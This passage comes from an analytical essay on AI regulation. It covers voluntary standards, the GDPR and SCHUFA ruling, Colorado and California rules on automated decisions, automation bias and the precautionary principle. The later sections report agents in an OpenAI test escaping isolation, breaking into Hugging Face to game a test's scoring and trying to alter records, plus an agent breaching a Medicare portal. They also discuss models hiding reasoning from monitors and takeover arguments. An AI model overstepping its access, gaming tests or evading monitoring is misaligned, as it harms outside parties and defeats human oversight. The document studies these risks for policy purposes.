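Those who prefer flexible standards have a strong case for keeping technical details out of law. If Congress had fixed a test for dangerous cyberattack abilities in 2023, the law would now require developers to run an obsolete test. But the coalition is right that the law should require testing. A rule that an independent auditor must examine every frontier model, have access to unfinished ones and report to the government would not become obsolete when the tests improve. The earlier commitments also support the coalition's position, since companies were least forthcoming about security and changed their frameworks when competition made them harder to keep. The accord's signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

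### How voluntary standards become binding

A voluntary standard can become legally binding without any change to its text, most simply through a contract. If the supermarket chain's contract for a CV ranker requires the supplier to keep an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a supplier that loses the certificate has broken the contract.

Legislators can also refer to a standard in a statute. A private association writes the National Electrical Code, and American states and cities have made it law by adopting it. The EU will do something similar with harmonised standards under the AI Act. A Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a defence if it finds and corrects its own violation and otherwise substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or a comparable framework. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their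 safety frameworks, and exposes them to penalties if they don't follow those frameworks.

Courts can give voluntary standards legal weight in negligence cases. Suppose a stroke-detection program misses strokes after an update, and a patient's lawyer shows that a recognised standard recommends testing every update. Even if the manufacturer never promised to follow the standard, a jury may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following a standard also helps a defendant show that it was careful, but doesn't guarantee that it wins. State attorneys general can sue a company for deception if it falsely advertises compliance.

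Legal recognition of a standard changes who makes the rules. The Texas statute refers to the most recent version of NIST's guidance, so NIST can alter the scope of a legal defence without a vote in Texas. This keeps the law up to date, but it gives power over the law to people whom voters did not elect. Industry experts fill many of the seats on standards committees because their employers can pay for the time and travel. People whom a CV ranker has rejected seldom take part, and they have to buy a copy of ISO/IEC 42001 to read it.

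## Rights for the people affected by automated decisions

Job applicants have little part in most of the approaches described so far. Risk-based laws place duties on the companies that make and use AI systems, and applicants benefit only if those companies carry them out properly. The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act gave no rights to the people subjected to AI, as Karen Yeung and Smuha (2025) note in *The European Union’s AI Act*. Supporters of a rights-based approach would give those people rights of their own.

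### Whether rights can be managed as risks

The rights-based objection to risk regulation starts from the premise that a fundamental right belongs to each person separately. An employer that refuses to interview a woman because of her sex cannot defend itself by proving that it treated 9,999 other applicants fairly.

The next premise is that risk management works with totals and accepts whatever harm remains once the total is low enough. The AI Act, for example, requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "acceptable". The hypothetical ranking system that wrongly rejects 200 of 20,000 qualified applicants a year costs them €600,000. Suppose one version spreads its errors evenly and another makes all 200 among the 1,000 qualified applicants who are disabled. The total expected harm is the same, but under the second version a qualified disabled applicant has a 20% chance of wrongful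 rejection and other qualified applicants have none.

If both premises hold, risk management is the wrong tool for rights, because a calculation of expected harm leaves out what a right protects. Smuha, Yeung and several colleagues criticised the draft AI Act in 2021 for taking too technocratic a view of fundamental rights. Daniel Leufer and Fanny Hidvégi argue in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* that the Act protects human rights less well because it moved away from the rights-based approach of EU data-protection law. Mantelero (2025) also criticises the Act's primarily risk-based approach in *The AI Act*.

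The premise about totals is too strong, because a risk manager can measure errors separately for each group. The AI Act also requires providers to look for discriminatory bias, which should reveal the problem with the second version. But a company can stay within a limit for every group and still treat an individual unfairly.

Defenders of risk regulation also reply that rights lawyers weigh interests too. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit most rights if it pursues a legitimate aim, is necessary for that aim and does not impose a disproportionate burden. This test is called proportionality. Discrimination law has a similar test. An employer may require warehouse staff to lift heavy boxes if the work really demands it, even though this excludes more women than men. Only a few rights, such as freedom from torture, allow no exceptions.

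This reply shows that a right may sometimes be weighed against other interests, but it does not justify letting the provider do the weighing. Suppose a €100,000 repair would stop the ranker from rejecting qualified disabled applicants. A court applying proportionality would ask whether the employer could choose good staff with less harm to these applicants. The repair would make that possible, so the unrepaired ranker would probably fail the test, however low its total harm. Under the AI Act, providers mostly judge for themselves what is acceptable. Smuha and Yeung's most convincing objections are to this delegation and to the lack of adequate redress.

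In *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, Pavlidis views the Act more favourably and argues that it uses rights as legal thresholds and as triggers for procedures. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit warn that combining product safety with fundamental rights may provide too little of both.

A more practical problem for the rights approach is that people seldom contest decisions. KFF, an American health research organisation, found that in 2023 insurers fully or partly denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval of treatment in Medicare Advantage, the private insurance plans for older Americans. Patients and their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of the appeals fully or partly succeeded. Software did not make all of these decisions, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. But if even a quarter of the denials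 that nobody appealed were wrong, about 700,000 mistakes went uncorrected.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

A rights-based law usually gives people the right to be told about an automated decision, get an explanation, correct their data, have a human review the decision and sue. Each right depends on the ones before it. An applicant who doesn't know that software ranked her will not ask why it ranked her low, and if she doesn't know why, she cannot tell the employer that its record of her last job is wrong. The right to sue lets her go to court if the employer ignores her.

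Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A company may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the company must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Other articles require companies to give people meaningful information about the logic involved and allow people to sue for compensation.

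Because the rule covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data-protection authorities say that such token approval does not count as human involvement. The rule is harder to apply when one company calculates a score and another acts on it.

The Court of Justice of the EU decided such a case in December 2023. A bank had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring company. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, called the weighting a trade secret, and said the bank had made the decision. The bank had never seen the calculation, so it could not explain it either. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if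 the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would be accountable to the applicant.

The court added in February 2025 that an explanation must show how the company actually used a person's data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. In that case, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which decides what the person may see.

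The SCHUFA reasoning could apply to a company that supplies CV-ranking software. If recruiters almost always reject applicants with low scores, the supplier may be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though it does not do the hiring.

### How the AI Act combines risk and rights

Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before a city first uses software to judge eligibility for housing support, for example, it must describe how and how often it will use the software, which people will be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the software, and what the city will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The city must send the results to the national authority.

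The assessment required by Article 27 applies risk management to rights, and it has the usual weakness that the organisation judges its own plans. The article sets no level of harm at which the city must abandon the software. The recruitment firm does not have to write an assessment, because it is private and hiring is not a public service.

The firm's applicants do benefit from Article 86, which legislators added after the Commission's proposal. A person can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers nearly all uses in Annex III, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It is broader than Article 22 because it applies even when a human makes the final decision. But it doesn't entitle the person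 to a new decision, and it will have little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

### Why Colorado's first law never took effect

Colorado also combined the two approaches in its AI Act of 2024, SB 24-205. The act covered systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about, for example, a person's job, home, loan, insurance or health care. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. An employer that used AI to rank CVs would have needed a risk management programme and yearly impact assessments. Rejected applicants could have obtained reasons, corrected their data and appealed.

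Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, including that the act would force developers to promote Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. The US Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later and argued that the act violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026).

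Colorado's attorney general then joined both opponents in asking the court to suspend the case, because legislators might soon replace the act. A magistrate judge paused enforcement on 27 April, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* reports. Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless xAI's challenge delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

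The April order allowed xAI to renew its challenge within 28 days of a new law or new rules (HR Dive, 2026). The case was still open in October (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). But the new law no longer contains the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was xAI's main target, and courts are usually more tolerant of laws that only require companies to disclose facts about their products.

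### What changed between the two Colorado laws

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent algorithmic discrimination | Reasonable care | No separate duty; ordinary discrimination law applies |
| Run a risk management programme | Yes | No |
| Assess impact | Yearly and after major changes | No |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | No |
| Inform deployers about the system | Uses, data, limits and bias testing | Uses, data, limits and instructions for human review |
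| Notify people beforehand | Yes | Yes; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain a bad outcome | Principal reasons and the system's role | The decision and the system's role, within 30 days |
| Correct personal data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Offer human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Private right to sue under the law | No | No |

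*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) describes the programmes and yearly assessments as two of the old act's most burdensome requirements. Very little moved from risk management to individual rights. Legislators kept rights the old act already contained, made some more precise, and removed most of the rest.

The loss is clearest with the ranker that wrongly rejects 200 disabled applicants. Each of them may receive a truthful explanation, such as a gap in employment, but none can see that 199 others were also wrongly rejected. A yearly impact assessment would have compared disabled applicants with the others. Under the new law, an employer has no specific duty to look for the pattern, although it can still lose a discrimination case.

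The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, makes such cases somewhat easier to bring. It divides responsibility for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and cancels contract terms that shift one company's liability to the other. Under its definition of meaningful human review, the reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant evidence, and not simply default to the software's output.

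The state attorney general must write detailed rules by 1 January 2027. The August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026), would restore the duty to give specific reasons. A company could not just cite its "internal standards". It would have to disclose any score it used, and to say so if it had inferred an applicant's social class from work history and address. After correcting an applicant's data, it would have to make the decision again with the right data.

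These rights may come too late for a job applicant. An employer could send the explanation after 30 days and, under the draft, take another 45 to complete a review. By then it will often have hired somebody else. The draft requires companies to suspend a bad outcome during the review "where possible", which helps a tenant facing the end of a lease more than an applicant for a job already filled.

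Enforcement is also weak. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before acting. The law covers employers, landlords, lenders and schools, but the legislature provided $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee, or two days a week.

### The dispute over "materially influence"

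The 2026 law applies only if software "materially influences" a decision. The software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers more than the old "substantial factor" test. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports the law firm Mintz's view that it does, while Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes the new test as harder to meet.

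Under the draft rules, the state presumes that a ranking influenced the decision if the ranking concerns the applicant, the recruiter looks at it, and the final decision agrees with it. A recruiter who hires from the top of a ranked list would meet these conditions, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*. The August draft offered two standards for rebutting the presumption, and in October the state chose the second, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy-law blog, judged easier for companies to meet. Under that standard, an employer must show that a recruiter with enough knowledge and authority independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, as Ogletree Deakins explains.

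In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects that the presumption equates agreement with influence. Arithmetic supports this objection. If a recruiter and a ranker each independently judge 90% of applicants correctly, they will agree about 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The presumption would cover all those decisions even if the recruiter gave the ranking no weight. But the employer can rebut the presumption and holds the evidence, whereas an applicant cannot prove what the recruiter was thinking. An employer could have recruiters record their own assessments before they see the ranking, which would provide evidence for a rebuttal and make the assessments more independent.

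The technology industry group CCIA (2026) wants a higher threshold, closer to California's. EPIC, by contrast, told the October hearing that many of the draft rules would let companies continue to avoid responsibility.

### California's narrower rules

California's rules on automated decisions, issued under its consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover only systems that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. IAPP explains that a system falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The rules also exclude many small businesses, while Colorado's law sets no minimum business size. The recruitment firm, whose turnover is €10 million, would probably be exempt in California unless it handled the data of at least 100,000 people or households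 a year or earned most of its revenue from selling data.

Where California's rules apply, they are stronger in some respects. A company must explain beforehand how the system works and what will happen to people who opt out. It must then either let them opt out or offer an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. A company need not offer either for a hiring tool if it uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Applicants still receive notice and can ask how the tool used their information. California's rules do not cover insurance or public benefits, which Colorado's do.

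California's approach assumes that a competent human reviewer removes much of the danger.

### Whether human review corrects machine errors

Experiments give good reason to doubt that assumption. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 45% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

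In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose among equally qualified candidates for 16 kinds of job. Participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations strongly favoured one race, participants followed them up to about 90% of the time. The participants were not professional recruiters with their own jobs at stake, but a recruiter with hundreds of applications may have even less time to question the recommendations.

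People are better at reviewing software's recommendations when they have information that the software lacks. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to help where people alone were better than the AI.

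An appeal is more likely than routine supervision to correct a wrong decision because the applicant can supply new facts and a different person can consider them. Colorado's August draft would bar the reviewer from using automated decision software and, where feasible, would require the reviewer to be someone who did not make the original decision. The AI Act's human oversight requirements for software that ranks CVs include neither rule.

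In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 government policies on human oversight. He concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that agencies should have to show that oversight works before they rely on it. An employer could test its recruiters' oversight by inserting 50 deliberately wrong rankings among 1,000 test applications and counting how many the recruiters correct. If they correct only five, the employer should not rely on them to catch real mistakes.

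## Whether the dangers justify acting before harm occurs

An employer that tests its recruiters with deliberately wrong rankings spends money before any real applicant has suffered. Most duties in the EU AI Act and the American frontier laws work the same way: somebody pays now to prevent harm that may never happen. The case for making such precautions compulsory has four premises:

1. AI can cause serious harm.
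2. The companies responsible do not bear the full cost of that harm.
3. Compensation afterwards comes too late, or never comes.
4. Rules that apply in advance would reduce the harm at an acceptable cost.

Supporters of rules graded by use and supporters of rules for frontier models accept all four. Supporters of rights for affected people mostly accept them too, but doubt that risk management is enough. Supporters of every other position reject at least one of the four.

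| Premise | Who disputes it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| AI can cause serious harm | Almost nobody for ordinary harm; many supporters of permissionless innovation for catastrophes | Nobody has shown that a catastrophe is likely |
| Companies do not bear the full cost | Supporters of voluntary standards, in part | Customers, investors and staff punish careless companies |
| Compensation comes too late or never | Supporters of liability and of existing law | Courts can already award damages, and insurance and easier proof would help them do it |
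| Advance rules help at an acceptable cost | Supporters of permissionless innovation; for general AI laws, supporters of sector regulators too | Officials know too little to choose the right precautions |

The argument's premises must all be true of the same harm. Evidence that hiring software discriminates does not justify a rule against AI-assisted cyberattacks, even if a safety test could prevent them. The argument therefore needs checking separately for harm that automated decisions already cause and for disasters that have not happened.

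### The benefits scandals and the wrongful arrests

Between about 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It ordered many of them to repay everything they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims. Some had lost their homes or marriages. Statistics Netherlands found that the authorities had taken more than 1,600 children of affected parents into care, though it could not show that the scandal was the reason.

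AI caused part of the harm. From 2013 the authority used a self-learning model to pick out applications likely to contain errors or fraud. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated the lack of Dutch citizenship as a sign of risk, and that the officials who reviewed a flagged application did not learn why the model had flagged it. But the authority also investigated whole groups of parents because of the childminding agency they used, and people rather than the model chose those groups. Officials demanded full repayment for mistakes as small as a missing signature, and the country's highest administrative court upheld this reading of the law until 2019. A fairer model would have spared some families, but it would have flagged others, and the same officials would have handled their cases.

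Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and counted the result as their income for every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year and then lived on unemployment benefit. Their yearly income was A$26,000, so the system recorded A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those without work. It then treated the person as having hidden income and demanded repayment unless they could prove otherwise.

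According to the Federal Court, the government claimed at least A$1.73 billion in invalid debts from about 433,000 people. Two mothers told a royal commission that their sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In 2023 the commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had designed it despite a 2014 warning from government lawyers that averaging income this way had no proper basis in law. Automation made the error much bigger, because staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 cases a year and the new system could start that many in a week.

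Wrongful arrests after face recognition are a clearer case of AI making the original mistake. In January 2020, police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches after software matched a blurred security image to an old driving licence photo. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. In January 2025 the Washington Post counted at least eight Americans wrongly arrested after such matches. The real number is probably higher, since police do not always tell defendants that they used the software. NIST found in 2019 that many face recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones. Even so, the police could have cleared most of the eight by checking an alibi or comparing tattoos.

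All three cases support the claim that compensation comes late. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in 2024, more than four years after his arrest. In September 2025, ten years after Robodebt began, the Australian government agreed to pay its victims another A$475 million. Compensation also cannot restore the years that children spent in care.

The cases give more mixed support to AI legislation. The Dutch model would now be high-risk under the EU AI Act, whose requirements on data and human oversight address its main faults. Robodebt would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A ban on averaging would have added little, since the officials were already breaking the law. The department needed oversight from somebody outside it with the power to stop them. In Detroit, by contrast, a narrow rule that imposes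 little burden deals with the problem. Under the settlement with Williams, the city's police may no longer arrest anyone based on a face recognition match alone.

### Who pays for unsafe AI

Governments caused most of that harm, so competition between companies does not explain it. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Kolt, 2024) gives several reasons why developers spend too little on the safety of the products they sell.

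One example is a tool that writes computer code. If the code contains a security flaw, the programmers who bought the tool lose a little, but the people who use the finished software lose most. These users have probably never heard of the tool. If they sued its developer, they could struggle to prove that it caused their losses, those losses might be too small to justify a lawsuit, and the developer might not pay the damages. The programmers might pay extra for a safer tool, but they often cannot tell which tools are safer. The developer also risks a competitor releasing a better product while it spends time on safety.

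Developers do bear some of the consequences when their systems cause harm. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training, moved staff to security work and kept its largest planned training run on hold. California then sued. But the premise is only that companies do not bear all of the consequences, which is hard to deny. OpenAI accepted these delays after the attack, although its own staff had seen warning signs weeks earlier.

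### Evidence of larger dangers before the summer of 2026

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than 100 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described harm from AI-assisted fraud, sexual deepfakes and cyberattacks as already happening. The evidence on biological weapons was less direct. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. The report also considered loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The experts judged that current systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ways, and they disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

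The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models completed about half of its apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Its testers had found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined. But for one type of biological misuse, this took them about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. Both sides of the debate over whether precautions work can cite these findings, because companies can make misuse much harder but have not made it impossible.

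These findings concern what models can do in tests. Before the summer of 2026, sceptics could fairly say that AI agents might never use these abilities to cause harm.

### The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. It had intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had turned off many of the safeguards it uses for customers. But the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a model the company had never planned to release.

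Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of these agents had an impossible task, because nobody had noticed that the software could not be broken into as the test required. They looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and the investigators concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Several agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and then carried on, while others refused to join.

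According to OpenAI, the agents gained no extra points by cheating, because their attack was meant to satisfy a check that the company's version of the test did not contain.

What people at OpenAI knew beforehand matters more for regulation. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled a related security problem in early July did not learn how serious the earlier activity was, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for similar cheating. It already had a system that monitors agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system would have alerted staff more than a day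 before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

METR's inquiry had limits that affect how far to trust it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they examined and could remove confidential information from their text. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. Because there was too much material to read, they relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. They also admit that they weighed some drafting decisions against the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, a risk that a government inspector with a legal right of entry would not face. They stand by their conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI.

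The Australian incident happened earlier but took longer to become public. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, also said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed", according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

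Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government documents to set out the delays day by day. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It did not tell the agency responsible until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an address for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

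Existing frontier AI laws might have done little to shorten this. California generally requires developers to report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

Australia responded with the *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, written in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The government accepted all 18 of its recommendations, including one to consider deadlines for reporting such incidents. That recommendation has not yet led to a legal duty, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). Ministers also plan a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", Information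 Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Neither incident did much damage, but they add two facts to the earlier evidence: agents attacked outside organisations without anyone telling them to, and a leading developer overlooked the signs. They also support the claim that advance rules can help, because OpenAI already had the precaution that was missing. A rule requiring developers to monitor their own tests would have been a small burden compared with the months of disruption that followed.

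That remedy may not last, though. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. A law that required only this kind of monitoring could soon stop protecting people.

### Loss of control or slow change

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Forbes Australia, he is concerned that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the scoring. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to control it.

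The argument behind such warnings starts from the fact that developers can reward a model only for what they can measure. A capable enough model will find ways to raise its measured score without doing the intended work. The surest way to get a high score is to control whatever produces it, including the people who could correct the model or switch it off. If models become much more capable than their supervisors, some may gain that control.

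The Hugging Face attack fits the early steps closely. Agents pursued a score in ways their developer had not intended, tried to interfere with the scoring and looked for ways to alter the records of their actions. One of the investigators, writing personally in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls it a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". But the attack is much weaker evidence for the final step, because taking lasting control from people who are resisting is far harder than breaking into computers that nobody is watching. The agents also got in each other's way, misunderstood the test and lost access once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening.

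Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Unlike Christiano and Hinton, they think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit the speed of AI's effects more than the technology does. For example, AI might discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years, so the three researchers would study how to speed up the trials.

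They also doubt that AI can yet improve itself without human researchers. AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading agents write AI research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. They do not assume this will remain true and plan to repeat the test.

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argued that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. It gave the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Experiences like this make hospitals careful about buying the next product.

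Slow adoption protects people only from products that somebody has to choose to use. It did not protect Hugging Face, because the agents came from a test inside OpenAI and no customer had adopted them. Adoption is also not reliably slow where caution matters most. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against the risks.

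Kapoor and colleagues have a better answer in what they call resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and failures. They consider it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so protection cannot depend on every developer being careful. The summer's incidents partly support their view. The agents got into Hugging Face partly with login details that users had left exposed on the internet, and a government inbox for security warnings was unmonitored overnight.

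If making a hospital more resilient to attacks cost $1 million, doing so for the roughly 6,000 hospitals in the United States would cost about $6 billion. Testing and monitoring at five AI laboratories would cost far less. But more resilient hospitals could also withstand attacks from criminals, foreign governments and models that anyone can download, which an American rule for developers would not stop.

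The dispute is mainly over expensive measures, such as licensing or long pauses in development, which make sense only if the danger is both very large and fairly close. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely but expects attacks to be common still has good reason to support a rule that hospitals must keep working backups. That rule also acts before harm occurs, but it puts the duty on the possible victim instead of the developer.

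### The precautionary principle

Supporters of early action on uncertain dangers often appeal to the precautionary principle. Governments endorsed a moderate version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, agreeing that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Stronger versions require whoever wants to introduce a technology to show that it is safe.

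The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions it requires. Suppose a regulator blocks a model because it might help criminals attack hospital networks. Without the model, hospitals may not find the flaws in their software before criminals do. The regulator cannot prove that blocking the model is safe either, so the principle forbids both choices. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risk of the new technology and ignore the risk of doing without it. Kolt agrees and cites pandemic lockdowns, some of which did harm by reducing access to health care.

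The objection defeats the strong version but hardly affects the moderate one, which requires measures to be cost-effective. The objection also doesn't settle what to do when nobody can say how likely a disaster is. Kolt borrows the term "black swan" from the writer Nassim Taleb for an event that is rare, extreme in its effects, hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt thinks AI could produce such events, for instance if automated systems caused crops to fail across a region, and argues that laws like the AI Act focus too little on them.

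For these cases, Kolt turns to maximin, a narrower rule that Sunstein has examined. It means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In an invented example, a country is deciding whether to require safety tests for a new kind of AI system.

| | If no disaster happens | If a disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | Gain of $100 billion | Loss of $10 trillion |
| Compulsory tests | Gain of $90 billion | Loss of $1 trillion |

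The tests cost $10 billion if all goes well and save $9 trillion if it does not. With *p* as the probability of disaster, they are worthwhile on average if

*p* × $9,000 billion > (1 − *p*) × $10 billion

This is true if *p* is higher than about 1 in 900. If informed estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, we can't tell from the calculation whether it is true. Under maximin, the tests are still the better choice, because the rule ignores *p* and compares only the losses of $10 trillion and $1 trillion.

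Ignoring probability is also maximin's weakness. A regulator following the rule would choose the tests even if they turned the gain of $100 billion into a loss of $900 billion and the chance of disaster were one in a billion. Sunstein therefore considers maximin generally a poor guide to policy, as Kolt acknowledges, but a useful one where nobody can assign probabilities. It is most reasonable when the precaution also costs little. It also requires that the options' worst outcomes clearly differ. If a ban on advanced AI in careful countries left development to reckless ones, the ban might lead to the same catastrophe as having no ban, and maximin would then give no reason to prefer either.

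Irreversibility is a separate reason for caution. A developer cannot take back a model once it has published the file for download. Waiting three months gives it time to learn more, and it can still publish afterwards. However, caution can also have irreversible effects. People can die because a medical program came too late, and laws that legislators call temporary often last for decades.

These points justify some precautions much more easily than others. Monitoring internal tests, protecting against theft and reporting incidents promptly cost little and seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A government need not believe Christiano's forecast to require them. Thierer's conditions for precaution would rule out even these measures if their only purpose were to prevent rare disasters. Halting development for years, however, could cost a great deal, and its worst possible outcomes are also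 bad, so its supporters do have to show that disaster is likely.

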